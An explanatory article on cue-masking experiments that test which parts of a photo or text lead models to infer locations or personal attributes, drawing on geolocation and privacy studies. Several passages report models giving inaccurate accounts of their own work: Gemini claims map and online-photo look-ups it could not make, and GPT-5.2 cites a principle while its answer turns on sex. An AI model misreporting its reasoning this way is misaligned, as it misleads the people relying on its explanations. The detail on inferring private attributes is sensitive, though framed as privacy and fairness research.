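# Cue-masking experiments: finding which parts of an input drive a model's inference

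## What a cue-masking experiment is

A cue-masking experiment tests which parts of an input a machine-learning model relies on to infer something the input does not state. The experimenter hides or rewrites one kind of evidence, asks the model the same question again, and counts how many answers are still correct. For example, the model might be asked to infer the city from a street photograph, a person's income from a few years of their forum posts, or a patient's race from a chest X-ray.

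Attribute inference means working out a fact that the input does not state. A cue is any part or property of the input that could support the inference, such as a shop sign, a dialect word or a type of vegetation. The model may not use a given cue, and the experimenter wants to find out whether it does.

Cue masking grew out of two older methods. In 2013, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded how far an image classifier's confidence in the right label fell at each position. This became known as an occlusion test. In 2018, several language research groups showed that a classifier given only the second of two sentences could guess, far more often than chance, whether it followed from the first. A score from such a deliberately incomplete input is called a partial-input baseline.

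### A street in Riga

*From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces IMAGEO-Bench, a benchmark that measures how well ten commercial and open models can locate photographs, and includes some of their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that accepts images, identified a narrow pedestrian street in one photograph as Tirgonu iela in the old town of Riga. It gave the highest possible confidence score and coordinates less than 200 metres from the recorded ones.

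The model gave reasons for its answer. The words "BERGA FASĀDES" appear on the gable of a pink building, and "fasādes" is Latvian for "facades." A fainter word below is Latvian for "restaurant." The gable is stepped, in the Hanseatic style of the Baltic ports. The street has cobbles and outdoor cafés.

Which of these cues led the model to answer Riga? The Latvian words would be enough to identify the country. The gable and the cobbles would fit several Baltic towns, so on their own they might have led the model to answer Tallinn. Or the model may have recognised the whole view, which tourists often photograph, and would have answered Riga even with the writing painted out. Each explanation fits the answer the model gave, and the model could have listed the same reasons in every case.

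Gemini's explanation singles out the linguistic evidence as definitive, but there are reasons to doubt this account. Li and colleagues' prompt required reasons under four headings (landmarks, text and signage, cultural indicators, spatial context), so the range of evidence in the answer partly reflects the required format. Worse, the explanation describes checking the building against maps of Riga, although the experimenters had barred access to outside sources. Gemini also mistook a bar in Tulum, Mexico, for one in New York City, again with top confidence, and its explanation described a match with online photos of the New York venue.

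*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) also found models inventing look-ups, citing Google Maps and Google Earth without having access to either. The study collected 800 written explanations from three champion-level players of GeoGuessr, a game of locating Street View scenes, and scored models by how far their explanations overlapped with the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91% of scenes, about as well as the weakest of the three experts, but its explanations scored 43, while the experts averaged 57 against one another. A small open model, Llama 3.2, named the right country 58% of the time, and its explanations scored 24. A language model that was given the location but not the picture, and made up plausible evidence, scored 18. These scores measure agreement with human experts, so a model whose explanation correctly listed cues that no human uses would also score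 badly.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer (here, another language model) predict the first model's answer in a slightly different case. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations cut the observers' error rate by 11 to 37%, but between 5 and 15% of explanations misled all five observer models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, points out that asking for an explanation can lower a model's accuracy, so the answer under study may differ from the one the model would have given without the request.

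So a model's account of itself is evidence, but of middling quality. Mayne and colleagues assessed that quality by comparing inputs that differed in one or two features and checking whether the answer changed. We can learn about a model this way even if it never explains itself.

### The experiment in five steps

1. Collect inputs with known answers, such as street photographs with recorded coordinates.
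2. List the candidate cues. For the Riga picture these would include the writing, the style of the buildings and the paving.
3. Hide one kind of cue in every input and leave the others alone: paint over the writing, keep the gables and the cobbles.
4. Ask the model the same question in the same words.
5. Compare the answers on the masked inputs with the answers on the originals.

The experiment needs many inputs. Li and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the output partly random, so a model can give different answers to the same photograph even with nothing masked. Riga might also be an unusual case. A pattern across a whole set of street scenes is easier to trust, and across such a set, Gemini's rate of naming the right city fell by more than half when the visible text was masked.

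Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) demonstrate the full procedure in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* They gathered 9,085 Street View images from eight parts of Greater Los Angeles and trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to tell the eight apart. Their candidate cues were text, vehicles, vegetation and sky. They left out roads and buildings because filling in such large areas could change the geometry of the scene. Automatic detectors found each cue, and an algorithm filled in the area where it had been. For every mask, they also made a random one with the same number of pixels to see how losing that much of the image affects the model by itself.

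They then counted how often the model's answer changed on the 1,363 test images. For one trained version of CLIP, removing vegetation changed 7.9% of answers and removing sky changed 5.7%. Removing vehicles changed just under 2%, as did removing text. The task helps to explain why text, such as shop signs, had so little effect. Neighbouring districts of one city share their languages, so a sign that would distinguish Latvia from Estonia may do little to distinguish Hollywood from Koreatown.

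Lee and colleagues describe these numbers as the model's sensitivity to the removals they carried out. They decline to rank the cues by causal importance because the masks differed in area and the detectors differed in quality. This is the right way to read any result of this kind, since the measurement is specific to the model, the way the cue was hidden and the set of inputs.

A cue-masking experiment shows whether a model's answer changes when part of the input is hidden, but not how the model reached that answer. Suppose a model places a building in Riga, and still answers "Riga" after the writing on the building is painted out of the image. The model may never have used the writing, or it may have used it at first and relied on the gable once the writing was gone. The experimenter can't tell which from the answers alone. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because a smeared patch in the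 middle of the building may confuse a model that wasn't using the words underneath.

### Why people run such experiments

Much of the interest in cue masking comes from concern about privacy. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that general-purpose language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary text. The researchers tested nine models on 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments, which they had labelled by hand for eight attributes, including age, income and location. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, got 85.5% of the attributes right with its first guess. In the paper's best-known example, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn" at a nasty intersection, and GPT-4 answers Melbourne, a city known for that manoeuvre.

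They then ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that replaced details such as places, names and dates with asterisks. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. This was effectively a cue-masking experiment, and it showed that deleting place names still leaves the model able to make most of its correct guesses. The models are old now, but the finding did not depend on the original profiles. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) repeated the main experiments with 18 models on invented comments in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* and reached the same conclusions.

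Someone who wants to keep their income private needs to know which posts to rewrite. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) built a system around GPT-4o that turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts and traces each inference back to the posts behind it, typically about 3% of a long Reddit history. Like Gemini's map check, the cited posts might have had no effect on the answer, so they tested this. They took 30 users whose attributes the system had inferred correctly, deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the network and asked again. The success rate dropped from 100% to 73%, compared with 88% when they deleted the same number of random posts from the same users. The cited posts therefore mattered more to the inferences than random ones did. But the system was still right nearly three times in four without them, so deleting them would not be enough to keep most of these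 attributes private.

Fairness is another reason to run these experiments, because a model's explanation can leave out the trait that decided the case. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which staying on course kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved, which exposed a dependence on sex that its explanation had left out. They rewrote the cue, where other experimenters would delete it. This case may not be typical of misleading explanations. In a task about predicting income, they found that changes in sex, race or age made a misleading explanation no more likely, while changes in education level raised the risk by about 40%.

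Other people want to change the model itself so that it stops making some inference, but the same ability is often wanted elsewhere. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes inference about users as both central to personalised assistants and a privacy risk. Before removing anything, a developer needs to know what the unwanted answers rest on. Losing facts about road furniture might be tolerable, but if the answers rest on reading signs, the developer would have to damage the model's ability to read. Masking can help narrow this down, but only indirectly, because painting over the sign in the Riga photograph removes the Latvian text from the input without changing the model's knowledge of Latvian.

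### Memory, knowledge and reasoning

What a model brings to the input falls roughly under three headings, and it is easy to run them together under the word "memorised".

Instance memory is recall of the particular photo, text or case from training. The Riga picture came from a public collection of street images. If Gemini had trained on that picture and its location, it could have returned the address without reading the text on the gable. To guard against this, Li and colleagues added 220 photographs of their own that had never been public. Staab and colleagues searched their Reddit data for memorised passages and found only a few common quotations and web addresses. Lee and colleagues could not rule out instance memory, because more than half of their test images came from the same spot as a training image, with the camera facing another way. Their model may therefore have learned individual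 street corners.

Domain knowledge means stored facts about a subject that also apply to inputs new to the model. An expert in *GeoRC* notes that short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap occur in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. A model that has learned this fact can use it on any road, including one that had never been photographed before.

General reasoning is the ability to combine evidence and rules on any subject. Suppose someone writes in 2014 that they turned 30 three years ago. Inferring that the writer is 33 takes arithmetic, but no facts about their country or profession.

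Most real inferences mix knowledge and reasoning, and how far masking can separate them is disputed, but the difference shows up in data. Staab and colleagues had human labellers rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Items at level 4 often needed a web search, for example to look up a local drink, but less reasoning than items at level 3. People found the level 4 items harder, but GPT-4 got 84% of them right, against 78% at level 3, presumably because it didn't need to look up such facts.

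## Choosing the cues and hiding them

An experimenter needs a list of candidate cues before hiding anything, and that list limits what the experiment can find. For example, masking the text, vehicles, vegetation and sky in street photographs will not reveal that the model was relying on the colour of the kerbs.

### Where the list comes from

The quickest way to get a list of cues is to ask the model. In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang and Cheng (2025) prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step about the locations of 300 Street View panoramas from large cities around the world. A second language model sorted the evidence in Gemini's reasoning into 16 types. Building style came up in 97% of cases, more than any other type, and vehicles came up least. For each type, Zhang and Cheng averaged Gemini's error over the panoramas where its reasoning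 included that type. Transit nodes, such as stations and bus stops, had the smallest average error, followed by language and text. Zhang and Cheng call any type with an average error below 100 km "decisive evidence."

The study can't support the label "decisive", because nobody hid any cues. Stations tend to be in busy districts with plenty of shop signs and well-known buildings, so Gemini could do well on pictures of stations without using the station. Gemini mentioned building style for nearly every picture, so the average error for those pictures had to be close to the 141 km average for the whole set. That average would be much the same whether Gemini relied on building style or ignored it. For building style to count as decisive, the nine or so pictures where Gemini didn't mention it would have needed an average error of about 1,500 km.

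The averages are also easily skewed. Zhang and Cheng found that models tend to be either very close or very wrong, so a few bad guesses can push a rarely mentioned type of cue far down the ranking. Vehicles did badly, but Street View blurs number plates, and they might do better in ordinary photographs. The explanations may also be unreliable. Zhang and Cheng describe a final stage in which Gemini checks its guess against Google Maps and Street View, but their account of the set-up mentions no such tools. These look-ups may be invented, like the one in the Riga example.

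In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave the model a fixed list of 20 types of clue, including "others" for anything not listed, and had it record what it saw before guessing the location. When Gemini 3 Flash placed a photograph within 1 km, it had mentioned signage 69.2% of the time and small pieces of infrastructure 65.7% of the time. When it placed a photograph less precisely, within 200 km, it had most often mentioned the type of environment (79.7%), plants and climate (both 75.4%). It makes sense that street signs would help to find a street and climate would help to find a region. But Shi and colleagues left out the photographs that Gemini got wrong. It may have mentioned signage just as often in those, so the figures don't show whether signage helped.

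Experts and reference works are another source of cues. The GeoGuessr champions whose explanations Talreja and colleagues collected know which countries use which bollards, and dialect dictionaries record which regions use which words. Lists from these sources don't depend on the model's own explanations, but they contain only cues that people notice. Lee and colleagues point out that Street View pictures taken at the same spot share capture conditions as well as buildings and plants. A model might use a cue such as the light on the day the pictures were taken, which few experts would list.

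Statistics can suggest cues without anyone's explanation. Lee and colleagues measured how much of each Los Angeles picture their four cues covered, then calculated an F statistic, the ratio of the variation between regions to the variation within them. It should be around 1 if the regions don't differ. It was 35.0 for vegetation and 10.9 for sky, the two highest values among the four cues. This shows that vegetation could help to tell the regions apart, but not that the model uses it, though the masking results suggested that it does. The statistic is also crude, because it measures only the area of greenery and can't distinguish a palm from an oak of the same size. Li and colleagues took the model's answers into account by estimating whether each cue was associated with smaller or larger errors. This is still a correlation, with the same weakness as the ranking of 16 types.

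The experimenter has to decide how broad each cue should be. "Text" can include a street name, the language of a menu and the logo of a coffee chain. Li and colleagues observe that in their indoor and brand-heavy photographs from a single country, the text was often just a chain name or a common business label, which adds little about location. If masking all text lowers accuracy, the experimenter still doesn't know whether the model was using the street name or only the alphabet.

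### Finding the cue in every input

With hundreds or thousands of inputs, software has to find the cues. Lee and colleagues used CRAFT, a text detector, to draw boxes around lettering, and YOLOv8n, a detector trained on everyday objects, to find vehicles. They used SegFormer, a segmentation model, to find plants and sky. It assigns every pixel to a category, so it works for things without a neat outline. Newer tools such as GroundedSAM take a written description of an object and return its outline, so the cue doesn't have to belong to a fixed category.

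For text, a named-entity recogniser uses context to mark the names of people, places and organisations. A gazetteer, which is a list of place names, reliably finds Leith but also flags the first word of "Reading is fun," because Reading is a town. A dialect word list finds "wee" but misses unusual grammar.

These tools find only what they are designed to find, which can distort comparisons between attributes. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran Reddit-style posts through Azure's commercial tool for masking personal details. A language model's accuracy at inferring the writer's location fell from 59.3% to 10.2%, but its accuracy on gender fell only from 89.0% to 78.7%, and on income it rose slightly, from 73.6% to 75.5%. An entity detector looks for place names, but a clue to gender such as "my husband" contains no name, so these results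 don't show that gender is impossible to hide. Results also depend on the texts and the model. GPT-4 still got most locations right after Staab and colleagues ran their texts through a commercial anonymiser.

### What missed cues cost

Detectors also miss cues of the kind they are meant to find. Suppose that hiding every shop sign in 100 photographs would cost the model 30 correct answers, which is a true accuracy drop of 30 points. The detector clears the signs completely from 80 photographs. In the other 20 it misses them, and the model reads the signs and answers as before. If the misses have nothing to do with how difficult the photographs are or how much the signs matter, about 80% of the 30 losses will show up:

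observed drop = share cleared × true drop = 0.8 × 30 = 24 points

Dividing the observed drop by the share of photographs cleared gives the true drop. The experimenter can estimate that share by checking a sample by eye. If they check 200 photographs and estimate the share at 80%, the margin of error is about 5.5 percentage points either way, so the corrected drop would be between about 28 and 32 points, before allowing for randomness in the model's answers.

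The correction fails if the misses are related to difficulty. The detector might miss small, distant signs that are often the only useful evidence in the picture. If 15 of the 30 losses come from the 20 photographs whose signs it missed, the observed drop is 15 points, and dividing by 0.8 gives about 19 instead of 30. Or the missed signs might be so faded that the model can't read them either. In that case the observed drop is the full 30 points, and the correction inflates it to 37.5.

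There is evidence that misses do cluster on hard inputs. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the cues in a photograph, then edits it repeatedly until a model can no longer locate it. For 12.1% of the photographs, Gemini couldn't name the right country even before any editing, so the system had no reliable cues to remove, although other models might well have located those photographs. Wu and colleagues therefore told Gemini the true location and asked what pointed to it. When they gave the same task to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, it overlooked highly relevant cues in several photographs despite being told the location.

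Detectors also produce false positives. If a text detector mistakes a patterned grille for lettering, the mask hides part of the architecture, and the experimenter will blame the model's resulting errors on the loss of text.

### Hiding a cue in an image

The simplest way to mask a cue is to cover it with a solid patch. The patch destroys everything beneath it, but its size and position remain visible, so a white rectangle over a shop door still shows that there was a sign. *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025), a study of photographs from South Korea, covered the key text in 120 images. Accuracy fell for all seven models tested, especially when a correct answer had to be within 1 km. The researchers had chosen images they considered high-risk, from commercial and recreational areas, so text probably has a smaller effect in a typical photograph.

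Blurring removes fine detail and leaves colour, position and rough shape. A weak blur may leave a street name legible. A strong blur makes it unreadable but may leave the colours and proportions of a national sign style.

Inpainting fills the hole so that it matches its surroundings. Lee and colleagues used an older algorithm that works inwards from the edge of the hole, extending the nearby pixels. It adds no new objects, but it can leave a smear. A generative model can fill the same hole with a convincing stretch of wall, so nothing looks missing. But the wall is itself a new cue, and it may lead the model being tested to infer a different country. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds misleading cues deliberately. In an optional part of the system, a segmentation model finds the cues that give away a location and an image generator replaces them with other textures,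 styles or objects.

Replacement swaps the true cue for a false one, such as a street sign from another city. Adding a cue leaves the original evidence in place and puts something misleading next to it. Wu and colleagues' system can replace text, replace an object, erase an object, add a decoy or shift the style of the background. When the system succeeded in hiding the city, erasing an object was the edit that finally hid it in 37.3% of cases. When it succeeded in hiding the country, erasing accounted for only 16.9%, and replacing text was the most common at 36.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that identifying a city often depends on one specific clue, such as a street sign, while evidence of the country is spread throughout the scene. That seems plausible, but the system chose its own edits and erased objects more often than it made any other edit, so the shares partly reflect how often it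 tried each one.

Cues such as texture and layout have no outline to paint over, so the experimenter has to alter the whole image. Lee and colleagues reduced some pictures to line drawings of their edges, which removes colour and shading but, as they note, keeps the outlines of letters, vehicles and windows. They cut other pictures into squares and shuffled the squares, which keeps the contents of each square but destroys the layout.

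Operations meant to remove one cue can also damage another. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured this on 800 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. They scored how much texture and shape survived each operation, with 1 for the untouched image. Both ways of removing texture also damaged shape. A Gaussian blur left 0.35 of the texture and 0.66 of the shape, and a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but is designed to spare edges, left 0.52 and 0.80. Shuffling a six-by-six grid, which removes shape, left all the texture and 0.18 of the shape. A similar check would be easy to do for signs by running text-reading software over the masked photographs to see what it can still read.

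### Hiding a cue in a text

The sentence "I left Leith for Glasgow last year, but my wee sister still lives in Leith" contains two place names, one of them repeated, and a Scottish word.

| Operation | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the names | I left for last year, but my wee sister still lives in. | The dialect word, and gaps in the grammar where the names stood |
| Neutral token | I left XXXX for XXXX last year, but my wee sister still lives in XXXX. | The dialect word, and the number and position of the hidden items |
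| Typed placeholder | I left PLACE for PLACE last year, but my wee sister still lives in PLACE. | The same, plus the fact that the hidden items are places |
| Consistent pseudonym | I left Selby for Derby last year, but my wee sister still lives in Selby. | The dialect word, and the fact that the sister lives where the writer used to |
| Generalisation | I left a port district for a big city last year, but my wee sister still lives in the port district. | The dialect word, the link between the two mentions, and the kind of place |
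| Dialect rewritten as standard English | I left Leith for Glasgow last year, but my little sister still lives in Leith. | Both place names |

The right choice depends on which attribute the model has to infer. A consistent pseudonym keeps the story intact, which is useful for inferring the writer's age or occupation. For location, pseudonyms such as Selby and Derby are false evidence of England. Numbered placeholders, such as PLACE-1 and PLACE-2, would keep the link between the two mentions without suggesting a location.

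Rewriting dialect is harder to control than swapping names. "Wee" has an obvious substitute, but a language model asked to standardise a whole post may also shorten the sentences, tidy the jokes and drop a local detail. If accuracy then falls, the experimenter can't be sure that the loss of dialect caused it.

The amount of text changed is a poor guide to the amount of evidence removed. Shen and colleagues also ran their posts through DIPPER, a paraphrasing model. The paraphrases shared little wording with the originals, scoring 0.25 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which identical texts score 1. Yet accuracy on location fell only from 59.3% to 56.1%. The Azure tool changed far less of the wording, with a BLEU score of 0.82, but removed most of the model's ability to infer location.

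Shen and colleagues' own method has a language model find, for each attribute, all the phrases that together reveal it. It then generalises or removes those the writer doesn't need to make their point. This cut accuracy on occupation to 20.4%, compared with 34.7% for Azure, and the edited posts scored 1.0 for readability, compared with 0.37 for Azure. The method looks better for protecting people, but it is harder to interpret as an experiment because the hidden phrases differ from post to post, so a low score can't be traced to any one kind of cue.

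### Removing a cue and contradicting it

Covering, deleting and generalising mostly remove evidence, while replacing a cue with a false one adds conflicting evidence. If a model still answers Riga after the experimenter removes the Latvian words from a photograph, it didn't need them. If the experimenter instead changes the words to Estonian and the model answers Tallinn, it followed the text over everything else in the photograph. The same model could give both results on the same photograph, so a successful misleading rewrite doesn't show that the original cue was necessary.

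Object recognition researchers have argued over this distinction for years. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of clocks. Convolutional networks, then the standard type of image classifier, mostly classified these pictures by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers took this to mean that the networks relied on texture.

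Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time instead. A standard network, ResNet50, kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but only 28% when they shuffled the squares of a six-by-six grid, which breaks up local shape. People kept 76% under the same shuffling. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the earlier pictures had favoured texture by spreading it over the background as well as the object. The comparison isn't entirely even because, by their own measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half the texture in place, while shuffling destroys more than four-fifths of the shape. Some of the network's 80% may therefore come from the remaining texture.

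*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) points out that a test with conflicting cues measures which cue dominates when the two disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on either. Even as a measure of dominance, the test is only fair if both cues are easy to make out. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that people could identify the shape in such pictures 78% of the time and the texture only 42% of the time. Kim et al. then made clearer pictures, with separate images for shape and for texture, and people identified the shape 99% of the time and the texture 87% of the time.

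In location inference, contradicting the revealing clues can lower accuracy far more than removing them. Shi and colleagues tested both on 525 photographs, using GPT-5-mini with web search. Removing the clues lowered the share of photographs the model placed within 25 km of the true location from 48.4% to 44.0%. Their own method, which chooses a false location with a similar climate and terrain and edits about three details per photograph to fit it, lowered the share to 9.1%. To make a sailing ship in San Diego appear to be in Sydney, for example, it changed the ship's name, the place names in the lettering and the flag. The 39-point fall doesn't measure how much the model depended on the edited details. Even the 4-point fall from removal is hard to interpret, because the model could use other cues instead.

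A misleading rewrite can also fail because the model detects it. In 65% of the cases where the model still located the photograph precisely after Shi and colleagues' edits, it had rejected the false evidence as inconsistent. Accuracy after a misleading rewrite also depends partly on the prompt. When Wu and colleagues told five models to look for manipulated or conflicting clues and discard them, average city accuracy on the edited photographs rose from 11.1% to 15.9%. Accuracy doesn't distinguish answers that moved to the false location from answers that were wrong in other ways, so anyone who wants to know whether the model followed the cue should count the first group separately.

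### The same cue edited five ways

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GeoCloak*, offer a direct comparison of the main operations. Their system shares its name with Wu and colleagues' but is a different one. They used 172 photographs of the kind people post on social media, and o3 as the model. First, o3 listed the cues in each photograph and gave each a relevance between 0 and 1. The system then ranked the cues by a score:

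score = 0.8 × (1 − share of the image covered) + 0.2 × relevance

GroundedSAM outlined the top-ranked cue. Xu and colleagues then covered that region with a white patch, blurred it, or used an image generator to remove the cue, replace it or add a false one. In the full system, o3 guessed the location shown in each of the three generated versions, and the system kept the version that moved o3's answer farthest from its original guess.

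| Edit to the top-ranked cue | Country | State | City | Street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.70% | 72.41% | 28.64% | 13.37% |
| Covered | 95.52% | 66.96% | 25.41% | 9.82% |
| Blurred | 93.15% | 64.11% | 23.96% | 10.12% |
| Inpainted away | 95.56% | 68.45% | 22.13% | 11.86% |
| Replaced | 75.86% | 46.57% | 15.39% | 9.25% |
| False cue added | 71.42% | 42.67% | 13.24% | 4.86% |
| Full system (one of the last three) | 72.18% | 39.64% | 9.35% | 3.14% |

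Covering the cue lowered city accuracy by about three points, or about six of the 172 photographs, which is too few to support a strong conclusion. When Xu and colleagues added random noise to the whole picture, o3's city accuracy rose by four points, or about seven photographs, though noise is very unlikely to help it recognise cities. The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of photographs (28.64% of 172 is 49.3), so the count may exclude some answers.

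The blur is also puzzling because Xu and colleagues give its strength as 0.1 without a unit. If that means 0.1 pixels, the blur would leave the picture practically unchanged, and the fall of nearly five points would be mostly noise. If it is relative to, say, the size of the region, the blur could be strong.

Replacing the cue and adding a false one had much larger effects. Replacement had an effect of 13 points for the city and 22 for the country, and addition had an effect of 15 and 26. In both cases, o3 was following false evidence. The generator worked inside the outlined region, so an added cue may sometimes have covered the real one, in which case adding a cue also replaced one. The full system's edits also lowered the accuracy of models that were not used to choose them. City accuracy fell from 44.57% to 11.76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 32.16% to 9.46% for GPT-5. On a second set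 of 600 street views from 60 cities, Gemini's city accuracy fell from 67.33% to 26.38%.

The score used to rank cues gives four times as much weight to smallness as to relevance, so the top-ranked cue is often just a small one. A sign that covers 2% of the picture and has a relevance of 0.3 scores 0.84, while a facade that covers 30% and has the highest possible relevance scores 0.76. This suits a privacy tool, which should change the photograph as little as possible. But because of this weighting, the small effect of removing the top-ranked cue doesn't show that o3 hardly needs its best evidence.

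Xu and colleagues tested the ranking by running the full system on different cues. City accuracy was 9.35% with the top-ranked cue, 16.31% with a random one and 20.63% with the lowest-ranked. They take this as support for their way of choosing cues, and it does support using it as a defence against o3. It doesn't show that o3 relied more on the top-ranked cues, because the system could use misleading edits, and o3 selected the most effective edit before being tested on it. Even with the lowest-ranked cue, this procedure reduced city accuracy slightly more than inpainting away the top-ranked one did. Testing which cues o3 needed would require removing the top-ranked, random and lowest-ranked cues in the same plain way, but Xu and colleagues report plain removal only for the top-ranked.

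## Measuring what accuracy remains

In an invented experiment, a model names the right city for 60% of 1,000 street photographs. When the experimenter paints over all the text, the model gets 30% right. The experimenter also paints over patches of the same size that contain no text, because paint can lower accuracy even when it hides no text. With this matched control mask, the model gets 52% right. One photograph in five comes from London, so a model that always answered London would score 20%. This is the guessing baseline, the accuracy a model can reach without any useful evidence.

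How much did the model depend on the text? The four numbers support several answers.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | original − masked = 60 − 30 | 30 points | Hiding text costs the model 30 points |
| Retention | masked ÷ original = 30 ÷ 60 | 0.50 | The model keeps half its accuracy without text |
| Baseline-corrected retention | (masked − baseline) ÷ (original − baseline) = 10 ÷ 40 | 0.25 | Without text, the model loses three quarters of its advantage over guessing |
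| Drop net of the control | control − masked = 52 − 30 | 22 points | Losing the text itself costs 22 points |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the "half its accuracy" headline overstates the model's remaining ability, because guessing alone could supply 20 of the remaining 30 points. The "three quarters" headline includes an 8-point drop caused by the paint rather than the text. Starting from the control's 52% instead of 60% gives a corrected retention of 10 ÷ 32, or 0.31.

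Drops and ratios can also rank two models in opposite orders. A model that falls from 90% to 50% loses more points than one that falls from 60% to 30% (40 against 30), but it retains a larger share of its accuracy (0.56 against 0.50). Similarly, when Lee and colleagues trained CLIP further, its accuracy on altered pictures rose but the share of accuracy it retained fell.

*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) measures how much a model relies on an input, such as an image, by swapping in the image from another test item and recording the drop in accuracy. Dividing the drop by the model's original accuracy allows a fair comparison of strong and weak models. Dividing it by the gap between a perfect score and the score for always giving the most common answer allows a comparison of tasks that differ in how easy they are to guess. In the invented experiment, these give 30 ÷ 60 =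 0.50 and 30 ÷ 80 = 0.375. Baseline-corrected retention uses both the model's original accuracy and the baseline, but it becomes erratic when the two are close. A model that falls from 24% to 22% against a baseline of 20% has a corrected retention of 0.50, based on a difference of two points.

### Setting the guessing baseline

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In Li and colleagues' global set of street photographs, 12.5% come from the United States, so always answering "United States" would give the right country for 12.5% of the photographs.

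A model may be able to guess better than that if the question contains hints, which experimenters can check by removing the image and asking the question alone. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, and 6.6% without the visual material. In other tests, the questions contain many more hints. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the questions from six image benchmarks without the images, and the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average. On such a benchmark, an experimenter could hide a cue, measure a retention of 0.75 and conclude that the model does well without that cue, when it would have scored as well with no image at all.

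The wording of the prompt affects this baseline. GPT-5.1 did worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. Without that notice, models often describe a picture that isn't there and answer from the description. If the prompts for the masked inputs don't mention guessing, the prompt for the baseline shouldn't either. For multiple-choice questions, *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) includes a condition that hides both the image and the question and asks for the most plausible option.

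The question "Which city is this?" contains no clue to the answer, so for locations the experimenter can pair it with a blank picture. The answers show the model's default guess, which is often a big city. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, showed models ten photographs from each of ten Nigerian cities. Only 10% of the photographs came from Lagos, but GPT-4o answered Lagos 43.7% of the time. For Brazil, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered São Paulo 60.3% of the time.

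Always naming the biggest city scores only 10% on an evenly balanced set like that one. Many collections contain far more pictures of big cities than of small ones, so the same habit scores well on them without any evidence. In the invented experiment, a model that answers London whenever it is unsure could get all 200 London photographs right with the text hidden, which would account for two thirds of its 300 correct answers. Reporting accuracy for London separately from the other cities would show this.

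The experimenter can also check how widely the answers spread. *AI Knows Where You Are* found that models often mistook mid-sized Korean cities for Seoul. It measured the spread of answers with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a model divides its answers more evenly among more cities. Entropy was 5.06 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.91 for Qwen2-VL-72B, an open model. If entropy falls when the experimenter hides a cue, the model is probably defaulting to the cities it guesses most often.

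### When only some inputs contain the cue

Painting over text can't remove evidence from a photograph that has no text. An average over the whole set therefore dilutes the effect:

average drop = share of inputs with the cue × drop among those inputs

Suppose only 400 of the 1,000 photographs contain text. The average drop of 30 points then means a drop of 75 points among those 400, because 0.4 × 75 = 30. For instance, the model might have got 380 of them right before masking (95%) and 80 afterwards (20%). If London's share is the same among these photographs, the model has fallen to the guessing baseline, and its corrected retention on them is zero. The retention of 0.25 for the whole set then comes entirely from the 600 photographs that had no text to hide.

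The 30-point average is more useful for deciding whether to blur the text in everything you post, and the 75-point average is more useful for studying how the model works. But the 75-point average covers only photographs with text, which probably come from busier streets than the rest and may differ in other ways.

### Distance and level of detail

A guess in the wrong suburb and a guess on the wrong continent both count as wrong cities, so location studies also report distances. Li and colleagues use the haversine formula, which gives the distance *d* between two points along the earth's surface:

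d = 2r × arcsin √( sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ/2) )

Here *r* is the earth's radius (6,371 km), φ₁ and φ₂ are the latitudes of the guess and the true location, and Δφ and Δλ are the differences in latitude and longitude. For Gemini's answer in Riga, the distance is about 174 metres.

The median distance error, the middle value when the errors are sorted by size, is less easily skewed than the mean. Gemini 2.5 Pro's median error on the global set was 4.2 km, but its mean error was 216.3 km.

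The median error can overstate the effect of masking, though. If 55% of guesses fall within 2 km of the truth, the median error is below 2 km. If masking cuts that share to 45%, the middle guess becomes one of the misplaced ones, and the median error might jump to hundreds of kilometres even though accuracy fell by only ten percentage points.

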